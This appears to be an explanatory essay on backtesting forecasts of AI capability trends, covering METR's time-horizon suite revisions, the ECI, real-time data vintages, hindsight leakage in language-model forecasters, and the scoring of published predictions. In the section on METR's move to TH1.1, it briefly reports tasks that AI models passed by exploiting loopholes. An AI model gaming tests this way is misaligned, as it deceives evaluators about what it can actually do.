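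The **reusable holdout**, which Dwork and colleagues published in 2015, prevents the analyst from learning too much about the held-out data in the first place. The analyst can't look at those data directly, and instead submits each specification to a program:

1. The program calculates the specification's score on the training data and on the held-out data.
2. If the two scores are close, it returns the training score, which reveals very little about the held-out data.
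3. If they differ by more than a threshold with some random noise in it, the program returns the held-out score with noise added.
4. After a certain number of answers of the second kind, the analyst has to stop or get new data.

The analyst can use earlier answers to decide what to try next, so they don't have to list every specification in advance. This addresses the problem of unrecorded searches, which invalidate the reality check.

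The method was designed for large collections of independent observations, such as patients or images. The noise has to hide any one observation's contribution to the average. With 10,000 observations, that contribution is so small that a little noise is enough, but with four half-years, each error makes up a quarter of the average. In the ECI example, a quarter of the straight line's average error is about 2 points, and the no-change forecast beats the line by the same amount on average. Noise large enough to hide one half-year would therefore also hide the difference between the forecasts.

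The other obstacle is that the data are already public. Anyone who backtests the time horizon or the ECI has probably seen the charts, and a program can't undo that. METR or Epoch AI could keep the results for new AI models private and release only noisy scores for submitted forecasts. Even then, forecasters would know roughly how capable the new models were from using them and from other benchmarks.

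## How does a backtest on today's data differ from a forecast made at the time?

The American index of leading indicators combines statistics that tend to turn before the rest of the economy, such as building permits, share prices and new orders. A recession began in November 1973, but the data available in September 1974, ten months later, showed the index still rising. By December 1989, the data had been revised and showed the index falling early enough to serve as a warning. Croushore (2005) uses this case in *Forecasting with Real-Time Macroeconomic Data* to show how misleading revised data can be.

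The Commerce Department had revised some of the statistics in the index, but it had made a larger change to how it constructed the index, because the index had missed the recession. A backtest on the 1989 data would show a warning that nobody received at the time.

Diebold and Rudebusch tested the index more systematically in 1991 by forecasting monthly industrial production for 1968 to 1988 with and without it. *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Real-Time Data* (Heij, van Dijk and Groenen, 2009) summarises and repeats their study. Adding the index improved the forecasts substantially on revised data, but the improvement disappeared on the vintages that forecasters had at the time, where past production alone often gave the best forecasts. Even this test was not fully real-time, because Diebold and Rudebusch used revised figures for past production.

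They suspected that officials had picked the index's components for their fit to past business cycles. McGuckin and Ozyildirim (2003), in *Real-Time Tests of the Leading Economic Index*, instead attribute most changes to better statistics becoming available or old ones being discontinued. They say that, according to the people involved, nobody ran formal fitting exercises. But they report that the components adopted in 1996 removed two false alarms from the index's history, and they don't entirely rule out that some components were chosen for their fit.

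The index did better over a later period, 1989 to 2009. Heij and colleagues found that it reduced the mean squared error of real-time forecasts of industrial production by 10 to 15%, which lowers the typical error by about 5 to 8%. It did not improve forecasts of a broader measure of current activity, although McGuckin and Ozyildirim had found that it did. All the methods that Heij and colleagues tried did considerably better on revised data.

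### Trends that change when more data arrive

A forecast can benefit from hindsight even if nobody revises the published figures. Economists often use the output gap, the difference between what an economy produces and its estimated trend. The estimated trend at any date depends partly on later output. If growth slows next year, a trend fitted to both years will make this year's output look further above trend than it did at the time.

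*The Unreliability of Output-Gap Estimates in Real Time* (Orphanides and van Norden, 2002) compared estimates of the output gap, the difference between output and its trend, made at the time with later ones, using several ways of calculating the trend. The revisions were about as large as the gap itself. Revised statistics caused some of the change, but most of it came from the difficulty of estimating a trend at the end of a series. *The Reliability of Inflation Forecasts Based on Output Gap Estimates* (Orphanides and van Norden, 2004) then used output-gap estimates to forecast inflation. Many of the later estimates seemed quite useful for forecasting, but those available at the time did much worse.

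An AI backtest has the same problem if it uses a smoothed series, or describes an AI model as "above trend" using a line fitted through later releases. Archiving the old scores isn't enough, because the tester also has to recalculate the trend at each forecast origin, using only the data available then.

### When revisions make little difference

To make real-time tests easier, Croushore and his colleague Tom Stark built an archive of mid-quarter snapshots, or vintages, of American economic data, starting in November 1965. *A real-time data set for macroeconomists* (Croushore and Stark, 2001) describes the archive and how large the revisions can be. The 1995 vintage shows business investment growing by 5.7% a year in the early 1990s, but the 1999 vintage shows only 2.7%. The estimate of total output growth for the first quarter of 1977 started at an annual rate of 5.2%, reached 9.6% in the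 1981 and 1982 vintages, and later fell to 4.9%.

Croushore and Stark also tested whether this matters for forecasts. They forecast output growth over the next four quarters from its own recent past, adding one quarter at a time. They did this once with the vintage of each date and once with the data of August 1999. These are the root mean square errors, in percentage points:

| Vintage that supplies the outcome | Forecasts from data of the time | Forecasts from August 1999 data |
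|---|---|---|
| August 1999 | 2.38 | 2.40 |
| One year after the forecast period | 2.67 | 2.70 |
| The last before the next major revision | 2.80 | 2.85 |

The forecasts made with the older data did slightly better, though the differences aren't statistically significant. Output growth is so hard to forecast this way that the errors are large compared with the revisions. Over separate five-year periods, the two sets of errors differed by about 0.2 points. Croushore reports that the revised data gave significantly better forecasts in some short periods and significantly worse ones in others. For inflation, the revised data also gave better forecasts over the whole period.

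The choice of outcome affected the error more than the choice of data for the forecasts. Moving down the table, which changes the outcome, raises the error by about 0.4 points in both columns. Croushore notes that no single vintage is right for every purpose. In the mid-1990s, for instance, forecasters were still predicting output adjusted for prices by an old method that the government was about to abandon, so the government never published a figure by that method for the period they were forecasting.

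### METR's move from TH1 to TH1.1

METR changed its task suite in a similar way in January 2026, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and updating 53. Only 102 of the 228 tasks in the new suite carried over unchanged. METR made the removals and many of the updates because of confusing descriptions, scoring errors, and tasks that an AI model could pass by exploiting a loophole. It also more than doubled the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31, but it had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

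These are the changes for five of the 14 AI models that METR re-estimated:

| AI model | TH1 (min) | TH1.1 (min) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The early value fell and the later ones rose, so the trend became steeper. GPT-5 came out 877 days after GPT-4. The doubling time implied by these two AI models alone is 877 divided by the number of doublings between them:

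- TH1: 877 / log₂(138/5.4) = 877 / 4.68 = 188 days
- TH1.1: 877 / log₂(214/3.5) = 877 / 5.93 = 148 days

METR's own fits use more AI models and show a similar change. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days. For the whole period since 2019, it hardly changed, going from 195.8 to 196.5 days. However, both fits use the same older values for the early AI models, which strongly affect the result, so they were likely to agree.

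METR also switched to different software for running the tests. When it ran five AI models on the old tasks with the new software, o3's horizon fell from 94 to 78 minutes and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. The horizons did not shift in a consistent direction, and METR considers the software a relatively small part of the overall change.

METR attributes the steeper trend mainly to the tasks. The change may be more than noise even though the new doubling time lies within the old confidence interval, because that interval shows how much the result would vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share many. METR updated the suite without rigid selection criteria, so it thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. TH1 and TH1.1 therefore measure slightly different things.

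### The August 2025 backtest with the data of August 2025

The small backtest of five AI models used GPT-5's revised horizon of 214 minutes to fit the trend as of August 2025. That figure depends on tasks that METR added to the suite five months later, so the backtest should have used the original figure of 138 minutes.

Repeating the backtest with the TH1 values changes the result. The expanding window again contains GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and GPT-5, and the rolling window drops GPT-4. Both windows are used to forecast Claude Opus 4.5.

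| Data | Window | Doubling time | Forecast (min) | METR's value (min) | Miss by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TH1 | Expanding | 191 days | 188 | 289 | 1.53 |
| TH1 | Rolling | 135 days | 254 | 289 | 1.14 |
| TH1.1 | Expanding | 153 days | 294 | 320 | 1.09 |
| TH1.1 | Rolling | 95 days | 504 | 320 | 1.58 |

The expanding window seems clearly better on the revised data, but the rolling window is more accurate on the TH1 data. A tester who backtests the expanding window on the revised data would report an error of 9%, but a forecaster using that window in August 2025 would have missed by 53%. That forecast would still have been closer than assuming no change, which missed by a factor of 2.09 on the TH1 data.

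These results don't show that the rolling window is better either, because both forecasts fall within METR's TH1 interval for Claude Opus 4.5, which runs from 110 to 1,268 minutes. The TH1 values here are the ones METR listed in January 2026, which may differ slightly from those of August. For example, METR originally gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 59 minutes, though using that figure would change the two forecasts by less than 4%.

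Economists have a way to find out where such a difference comes from. Croushore credits it to Rosanne Cole, who in 1969 changed the inputs to a forecast one step at a time. Applied to the line through GPT-4 and GPT-5, it gives:

1. With the old values and the old doubling time, the forecast for Claude Opus 4.5 is 206 minutes.
2. Starting from GPT-5's new value but keeping the old doubling time raises it to 320 minutes.
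3. Using the new doubling time as well raises it to 357 minutes.

The higher starting point multiplies the forecast by 1.55, while the faster growth multiplies it by only 1.11. Over such a short period, a revision to the latest AI model's measured value affects the forecast more than the change in slope does, though the slope would matter more over several years.

The tester also has to decide which measurement for Claude Opus 4.5 counts as the outcome. METR's first value, 289 minutes, is fairest to a forecaster who was predicting what METR would report. The revised value, 320 minutes, is the better choice if the forecaster was predicting ability itself and TH1.1 measures it better. Scoring only against the value that makes the forecast look best is harder to defend. Against 320 minutes, the forecasts made with TH1 data miss by factors of 1.70 and 1.26, and the rolling window's forecast is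 still the closer one.

This problem persists over time. *The Federal Reserve's output gap* re-examines a 2016 finding by Edge and Rudd that the central bank's real-time estimates of the output gap had become more reliable since the mid-1990s. Much of the improvement disappears if the final estimates include revisions made after the global financial crisis.

### Corrections to the time horizon, the ECI and FrontierMath

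METR revised its values again in March 2026, when it removed the mistaken penalty from its fits. According to METR, the penalty had tended to raise the 50% horizons of strong AI models and lower those of weak ones. Removing it therefore makes the trend less steep, whereas the new tasks had made it steeper two months earlier. If Claude Opus 4.5's horizon fell by 20%, the largest reduction METR gives, and GPT-4's did not change, the doubling time between them would rise from 151 to 159 days.

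A date alone may not identify a vintage. In May 2026, METR's page of current values used TH1.1, but its FAQ still gave GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, which was the TH1 figure. Anyone who copied numbers from both parts would have mixed two series.

The ECI can change whenever Epoch AI adds data, even if it finds no mistake, because Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together. Rearranging the index's formula shows how a change spreads. For one benchmark with difficulty D and slope α, an AI model's score s implies a capability of

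C = D + (1/α) × ln(s / (1 − s))

If later results lower the estimate of D by 5 points, the capability implied by an unchanged benchmark score also falls by 5 points. The AI model's index score changes less, because it also depends on other benchmarks. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, since few AI models do well on them yet. The index scores of the leading AI models may therefore be especially likely to change.

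Later benchmark results give a backtest from 2024 hindsight, because they help to place the AI models of 2024 relative to one another. Fixing the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 doesn't prevent this, since the distances between other models can still change. Using GPT-5 to fix the scale does no harm, even though it didn't exist in 2024, because stretching or shifting the whole scale affects every forecast and outcome alike.

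No real vintage of the ECI exists for 2024 because Epoch AI hadn't created the index yet. Likewise, METR's time horizon has no real vintages from before March 2025. A tester can reconstruct what either measure might have shown at an earlier origin, but only by using a measure that was invented later. The ECI is relatively easy to reconstruct because Ho and colleagues published their code and a fit takes several seconds at most. A tester could refit the index at every origin, but would have to leave out all scores published after that origin, including scores of old AI models on new benchmarks.

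Individual benchmarks need corrections too. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, after finding errors in 42% of them. The hardest tier went from 50 problems to 43. If the stored answer to a problem is wrong, an AI model gets no credit for solving it correctly, so old and new scores aren't directly comparable. FrontierMath is one of the benchmarks in the ECI, so corrected scores can change that index too.

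### Measurements that came late or never

Charts of AI progress plot each model at its release date, but forecasters often learn its score later. METR says that a time-horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, though the delay varies. According to its update log, METR added o3 on the day of its release and GPT-5 the day before its release, but did not publish a horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, until 19 December. A backtest that simulates a forecast made on 1 December should therefore leave Claude Opus 4.5 out of the fit, even though it was already on sale.

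METR doesn't measure every leading AI model. In May 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent releases without a time horizon. It tends to prioritize evaluations that people use to assess the risks of autonomous AI, and tells readers not to treat its results as a complete record. If METR later fills a gap, a backtest on the completed series will include an observation that forecasters didn't have at the time. The ECI has a similar delay because, in the version that Ho and colleagues describe, an AI model needs scores on at least four benchmarks before it is included in the fit.

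Economic statisticians can often apply a new method to old records, but testing an old AI model on new tasks requires access to the model, and developers withdraw old models. METR ran the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and o1-preview on the new tasks, using its own old software, before they became unavailable. Some other models were already unavailable. A revised AI series can therefore mix new and old measurements that no later work can make consistent.

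The simplest remedy is to save a dated copy of each series, including the scores, task list and code, whenever its publisher changes it. METR has published its data for both TH1 and TH1.1, which makes the comparison above possible. A tester still needs the publication dates to know which values a forecaster could have used.

### When a language model makes the forecast

Researchers increasingly ask language models to forecast events, and test them on questions whose answers are already known. Unlike a straight line fitted to data up to August 2025, a language model given the same data may also use information about later months, because its training data may include it. Asked for the horizon of the next leading AI model, it may repeat METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.5.

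Telling a language model to ignore everything after August does not remove what it learned about later events. Those events may still influence its forecast, even if it doesn't mention them. It could also recommend an exponential curve because later articles praised that curve, without recalling any particular value. The same leak is possible when a language model works only as an analyst, choosing the start date or writing the backtest code.

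Even occasional recall can make a forecaster look more accurate than it is. Suppose it typically misses by a factor of 1.5 but remembers a quarter of the answers exactly. Its reported miss, as a geometric average, would be 1.5^0.75, or about 1.36. The forecasts alone wouldn't show which answers it had remembered.

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka and colleagues (2025) describe several ways later information can get into backtests. Web searches can return it even when results are limited to pages from before a certain date. The choice of questions can also reveal answers. For example, a test made in 2026 might include only settled questions, one of which asks whether an AI model will reach a one-month time horizon before 2030. In 2026, that question can be settled only if the answer is yes, so the forecaster can infer the answer from the question's inclusion.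 Paleka and colleagues conclude that claims that language models match human forecasters need more caution.

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, found that language models could recall exact values of some economic statistics from the period covered by their training. The models still used this knowledge when told to respect a historical cut-off date. Hiding names in the text did little to prevent this, because the models could often work out what the text was about from a few clues.

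*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) compared language models that didn't know an outcome with models that knew it but were told to ignore it. The two still performed very differently. Asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't solve the problem, even when the written reasoning didn't mention later events. A tester therefore can't confirm that a forecast is free of hindsight by reading the model's explanation.

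A language model whose training ended before the forecast origin avoids this form of leakage, provided the tester also keeps later documents out of its search results. But the newest language models can then be tested on only the few months since their training ended, and an older one may forecast less well than the one people want to use. To backtest METR's trend from August 2025, a tester has to choose between a language model from that time and a better one whose training data may include the outcome.

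## How have AI extrapolations published in advance fared?

A forecast published before the outcome can't have used hindsight, whether it came from a person or a language model. The best-known example for AI is METR's March 2025 extrapolation, and METR has since measured enough new AI models to score it for the first time.

### METR's two trends of March 2025

The doubling times have to come from the first version of METR's paper, because METR added o3, which is one of the outcomes, to the later version. In the first version, Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 212 days, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249. They put the best AI model of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 59 minutes. For an AI model released d days later, the forecast is

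horizon = 59 × 2^(d/212) minutes

Claude Opus 4.5 came out 273 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so its forecast horizon is 144 minutes. On the same task suite, TH1, METR measured 289 minutes, twice as long. The ends of the interval for the doubling time give forecasts of 178 and 126 minutes, which are also too low. But METR's interval for the measurement runs from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so the true horizon could still be close to the forecast.

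This calculation starts from the latest measured horizon, that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was above the fitted line. Starting from the line instead gives a lower forecast. Kwa and colleagues' central forecast was that the horizon would reach 167 hours in late 2029. Counting back from that date at one doubling every 212 days puts the line at 75 to 100 minutes in November 2025, which would be too low by a factor of about 3 to 4.

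The same paper also contained a faster trend. For AI models from 2024, Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 104 days. In the blog post that accompanied the paper, Kwa and colleagues wrote that a fit to 2024 and 2025 would bring the date for month-long tasks forward by about two and a half years, which implies a doubling time of roughly 110 days. The table uses 104 days for the faster trend and starts both trends from Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

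| AI model | Released | Seven-month trend (min) | Faster trend (min) | METR's TH1 value (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 70 | 83 | 94 |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 92 | 145 | 109 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 101 | 176 | 138 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | 142 | 352 | 173 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 144 | 364 | 289 |

The seven-month trend's forecasts were too low for every AI model, and the faster trend's were too high for every model except o3. Their geometric mean errors were almost equal, at factors of 1.40 and 1.38, compared with 2.5 for a forecast that horizons would stay at 59 minutes. All ten trend forecasts fall inside METR's intervals for the measured values.

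The ranking of the two trends changed as results came in. Over the first four AI models, the seven-month trend missed by an average factor of 1.28 and the faster one by 1.41, so a comparison made before METR published Claude Opus 4.5's horizon would have favored the slower trend. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in early February 2026. The seven-month trend gives it a horizon of 3 hours and the faster trend gives 10, while METR's estimate is about 12 hours, with an interval of roughly 5 to 66. That estimate is a TH1.1 value, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet has nearly the same horizon on both suites. With this sixth outcome included, the average miss is a factor of 1.66 for the seven-month trend and 1.35 for the faster one.

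The faster trend has the better record so far, but someone who now presents it as METR's forecast is choosing between two published trends after seeing the results. Kwa and colleagues used the seven-month trend for their main forecast. They had much less confidence in the faster one, although they wrote in their blog post that there were reasons to think recent trends predict better than those from before 2024. A reader could have chosen the faster trend in March 2025 without hindsight, but would need a record of that choice.

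Another, less obvious reason for caution about the faster trend was that longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI models in the range of 2 to 30 minutes, as Nguyen and Fithian found. The 2024 models in METR's first version had horizons between 6 minutes (Claude 3 Opus) and 39 minutes (o1), mostly within that range, and crossing it may account for part of the rapid growth in horizons.

Kwa and colleagues also published a range that covers both trends. They were fairly confident that horizons would double one to four times a year, which implies horizons of 99 to 469 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 2 to 14 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Both of METR's estimates fall within these ranges, but the upper ends are about five and seven times the lower ends.

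### A curve that levels off at about three hours

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data support a coming plateau about as well as they support exponential growth. They fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to the horizons of 15 AI models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max:

h = γ / (1 + e^(−(δ₁d + δ₂)))

Here h is the horizon, d is the release date, and γ, δ₁ and δ₂ are parameters. The sigmoid rises towards a ceiling of γ. Its mean squared error was 27 square minutes, compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve. The sigmoid's growth began to slow on 6 June 2025, eight months before the date on the preprint.

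Ge and colleagues don't state the ceiling, but it can be estimated from the date of their curve's inflection point, early June 2025. A sigmoid is at half its ceiling at its inflection point. METR's TH1 values were 94 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 109 minutes for Grok 4 in July, so the curve was probably at about 100 minutes in early June, which puts the ceiling at about 200 minutes.

The reported error also limits how far off this estimate can be. With a mean squared error of 27.4 over 15 AI models, the squared errors total 411, so no model can be more than √411, or about 20, minutes from the curve. The curve must therefore be above 73 minutes at o3's release and below 130 minutes at Grok 4's. Its inflection point lies between these dates, so the ceiling is between about 150 and 260 minutes.

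Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 289 minutes is above that whole range. The model isn't in Ge and colleagues' table, which ends with an AI model released five days earlier. METR had published Claude Opus 4.5's horizon seven weeks before the date on the preprint, so this comparison uses data left out of the fit but isn't a prospective test. The comparison is also weak evidence, because METR's interval for the model includes every possible value of the ceiling.

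Claude Opus 4.6 is stronger evidence against the curve. Its horizon of about 12 hours is more than three times the ceiling. METR measured it on TH1.1, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. If Opus 4.6's horizon rose by the same percentage, removing that increase would leave 7.7 hours, which is still above the ceiling. The lower end of its interval would then be about 205 minutes, roughly equal to the ceiling.

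Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* ranks the paper first in a list of mistaken predictions that a trend was about to level off. Forecasts of solar power and birth rates that repeatedly made the same mistake rank second and third. But the seven-month exponential did no better on Claude Opus 4.6. It gives 3 hours for February 2026, the sigmoid's ceiling is a little over 3, and both were too low by a similar factor. The two curves would differ greatly by 2028.

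Ge and colleagues also say they weren't trying to make a rigorous forecast. They wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, and they considered continued exponential growth plausible. The later Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data supports their general point, because a saturating curve fitted about as well as the others there too. METR had made a similar point in the first version of its paper, saying that the early part of a sigmoid looks like an exponential, so it is essentially impossible to predict when a plateau will come without signs of levelling off.

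The low squared error was poor evidence for this particular plateau, though. Ge and colleagues fitted and scored the sigmoid on the same 15 AI models, so the error didn't test its predictions. The sigmoid also has three parameters, while the exponential has two. Ge and colleagues chose the sigmoid's parameters to minimise squared error in minutes, while METR's fit minimises errors in logarithms, so comparing the two in minutes favours the sigmoid. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair.

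Measuring error in squared minutes also gives almost all the weight to the newest AI models. Missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon by 10% adds 20 to the mean squared error, while predicting a horizon of zero for GPT-4 adds only 2. A curve that closely fits the last few points can therefore have a low error even if it is badly wrong about earlier growth.

Their second specification multiplies two sigmoids, one for the underlying ability of AI models and one for what reasoning adds. They prove that a product of sigmoids that turn one after another can keep growing rapidly until the last one turns. In their fit, underlying ability turned in November 2024 and reasoning turns on 6 June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off, so it would also have been much too low for Claude Opus 4.6.

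This second forecast is hard to prove wrong. Ge and colleagues expect a plateau unless there is another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning. If horizons keep rising, a defender can say that a breakthrough happened, and the paper gives no way to recognise one apart from the rise itself.

### Forecasts of benchmark scores

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues used a backtest to choose the method for their forecasts of early 2026. They compared six ways of predicting the scores of leading AI models, using 38 models and six benchmarks. Some methods predicted the score directly from release date or training compute. Others first predicted a general measure of ability, then converted it to a score with an S-curve.

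The best method, with a typical error of 8.2 percentage points, measured an AI model's ability using the main pattern shared by its benchmark scores. The runner-up, at 9.5 points, used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two answers they prefer. Forecasting directly from release dates gave an error of 12.5 points. Pimpale and colleagues chose the runner-up because nearly all leading AI models had a Chatbot Arena rating, while many lacked some of the benchmark scores, a reason that doesn't depend on how the forecasts would turn out.

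They published two forecasts for most benchmarks. The lower one assumes a simple set-up with basic tools, and the higher one assumes the best publicly known set-up. For January 2026 they forecast:

| Benchmark | Simple set-up | Best known set-up |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity challenges) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (research engineering, expert baseline = 1) | 0.73 | no forecast |

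(One passage of the paper gives 55% and 85% for SWE-bench Verified.)

Anthropic reported a score of 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. That is about 6 points below the higher forecast, a smaller miss than the typical error in the backtest, and 27 points above the lower one. The higher forecast is the more natural comparison because developers usually try to get good results from their own AI models, but the 33-point gap between the forecasts leaves a lot of room to argue about which one applies.

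The benchmark was also a poor target. The faulty tests OpenAI found in its audit affect at least about 82 of the 500 problems, so an AI model that solved every problem correctly, without having seen the expected solutions, might score as little as 84%. The forecast of 87% was close to or above the highest score an AI model could earn by ability alone, but nobody knew this when Pimpale and colleagues published it.

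The backtest by Pimpale and colleagues was a limited guide to the accuracy of forecasts like theirs. Some of its scoring periods lasted only two months, while the forecasts reached almost a year ahead. It also used different benchmarks from the three they forecast, and most of the AI models in it predated reasoning models. They warned that their forecasts might be too low because of reasoning models.

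Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) went further and registered their predictions in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They condensed an AI model's scores on standard benchmarks into three numbers and used an S-curve to predict its score on another task. In May 2024 they published the fitted formulas and promised to report after four months how well the formulas predicted the scores of new models.

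By 1 September, Ruan and colleagues had collected 20 new AI models, including the very large Llama 3.1-405B. Their predictions were accurate on tasks such as unscrambling words, where earlier researchers had thought ability appeared suddenly. They described their predictions for school mathematics problems with plain prompts as "a bit off", but these were still better than predictions based on training compute.

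The registration covered only part of what Ruan and colleagues later reported. They also tried the method on three harder benchmarks, but they chose the tasks and each benchmark's cut-off between fitting and scoring afterwards, so those results are a backtest. The registered part is a prospective test of how scores on different benchmarks relate to one another. The formulas need a new AI model's scores on standard benchmarks as inputs, so they can't forecast when an AI model will reach a given level.

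Lukas Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, from December 2020, used data from GPT-3 to predict how future AI models would do on language tests, according to Pimpale and colleagues. It related test results to training loss or compute, as Ruan and colleagues describe, and Finnveden later added newer AI models to his charts. The forecast has a similar limitation, because a reader also has to predict compute to get a date from it. The compute prediction could easily be the larger source of error, since the small fit to OpenAI's 2018 examples overestimated GPT-3's compute by a factor of 136.

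### A forecast revised after a month

On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, published forecasts for the end of the year. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* restates them and explains why she soon thought them too low. Her median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon was 24 hours. She gave a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40.

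She started from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December, and she raised this to 24 because growth might have sped up. Going from 320 minutes to 24 hours by December requires a doubling time of about 185 days.

Weeks later, METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra didn't take the number literally, because METR had few long tasks. But Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and AI agents elsewhere had written a web browser and a compiler. She now guessed that horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. To grow that much from 12 hours in February, horizons would have to double in less than about 108 days each time.

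The change is very large compared with her stated uncertainty. If her January forecast followed a log-normal distribution, it implied only about a 1% chance of a horizon above 100 hours. A month later, she thought that outcome was more likely than not.

The revision is a new forecast, made later and with more data. It isn't hindsight, because nobody yet knew what the horizon would be at the end of the year. It doesn't replace the January forecast, so someone scoring Cotra's record should count both, each with its own date.

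It may be impossible to score either forecast on the task suite Cotra had in mind. METR warns against relying on TH1.1 values above 16 hours, and Cotra gave about an 80% chance to outcomes above 15 hours. She expected METR to struggle to create similar tasks long enough to measure AI models at the end of 2026. A suite with longer tasks of other kinds might give a clear result, but it wouldn't measure quite what she forecast.

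### What a forecast has to fix in advance

These cases show that a forecaster needs to write down the full specification, including the parameter values and the starting point. For example, METR's 212-day trend gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 144 minutes when extrapolated from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but 75 to 100 minutes when extrapolated from the fitted line. A forecaster who plans to refit the curve as data arrive should also publish the code and the rule for refitting.

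The forecaster also has to name the data source and the version of the test. For a time horizon, that means choosing between METR's TH1 and TH1.1, and between the first value METR publishes and the latest revision. The forecaster should also specify a fallback in case METR retires the suite, such as converting the result with AI models that METR has measured on both suites, or declaring the forecast void.

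The choice of AI model can determine which forecast looks more accurate. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days apart in November 2025. The seven-month trend missed by a factor of 1.2 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 2.0 for Claude Opus 4.5, while the faster trend missed by 2.0 and 1.3, respectively. A forecaster can prevent the scorer from choosing between them by predicting "the longest horizon of any AI model released by 30 November" rather than a horizon "for November 2025".

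The scoring rule can also change which trend scores better. Over the five AI models in the first table, the faster trend has a slightly smaller error when measured as a ratio. In minutes, its root mean square error is larger, at 90 compared with 70 for the seven-month trend, because it overshot GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by almost three hours.

A forecast with a range needs a rule that doesn't reward very wide ranges. One common choice is the interval score, where lower is better. For a range that should contain the outcome 60% of the time, it is

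score = width + 5 × (distance of the outcome from the range)

The score is the width of the range plus 5 times the distance from the range to the outcome, both measured in doublings, and lower is better. The distance is zero if the outcome falls inside the range. Cotra's range of 15 to 40 hours is 1.4 doublings wide. If the horizon reaches 24 hours, she scores 1.4, and a rival who gave a range of 10 to 100 hours scores 3.3. If it reaches 100 hours, Cotra scores 8.0 and the rival still scores 3.3. The factor of 5 is 2 divided by 0.4, the chance that the outcome falls outside the range. With this factor, forecasters get the best score on average by giving the range they actually believe.

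A forecast needs a scoring date and a public copy that the forecaster can't quietly change. Ruan and colleagues' promise to report their results on a set date is also worth copying, because a forecaster who has promised this can't stay silent about failed predictions without breaking the promise.

### What publishing in advance can't fix

Hindsight can still affect which published forecast someone chooses. Suppose eight forecasters publish doubling times for METR's horizon, spread evenly in ratio between three months and a year. If the true doubling time falls within that range, at least one forecast will be within about 10% of it. That forecaster will look skilled even if all eight picked their numbers at random. The best-of-n calculation applies here as it does to eight curves in a backtest.

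The opposite selection happens too. Astral Codex Ten's list includes only failed predictions of a plateau, so it can't show how often such predictions succeed. To measure that, someone would have to collect the forecasts before knowing how they turned out and then score all of them.

Vague wording makes forecasts hard to score. In the abstract of its paper, METR predicts that within five years AI systems will be able to automate "many" software tasks that take people a month, without saying how many. The body of the paper uses a more precise threshold, a 50% horizon of 167 hours. A post on Astral Codex Ten suggests that, if we know nothing else about AI progress, we should expect the trend to last about as long again as it already has. After seven years, this gives a 22% chance (1 − 7/9) that the trend ends within the next two. That probability is specific, but the post doesn't define which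 series to watch or how large a change would count as an end.

A very wide range can also make a forecast hard to test. Pimpale and colleagues' 95% interval for when AI models will match the expert baseline on RE-Bench runs from August 2025 to May 2033. The width fairly reflects how little data they had, but few plausible outcomes would count against the forecast.

So far, even precise forecasts can be checked against only a few outcomes. If the horizon at the end of 2026 is above 40 hours, it will be in the top fifth of Cotra's January forecast. That would be weak evidence against her forecast, because one outcome in five should fall there if her probabilities are right. The answer to a yes-or-no question is even weaker evidence. Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2026. If that doesn't happen, a forecaster who said 2% will score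 only slightly better than she does.

The outcomes for METR's trend are also not fully independent of each other. All five forecasts in the first table start from the same 59-minute estimate, so an error in that value shifts them all by the same factor. The measurements also share most of their tasks. METR's forecast for month-long tasks would be a harder test, but scoring it will require a task suite that can measure a 167-hour horizon.
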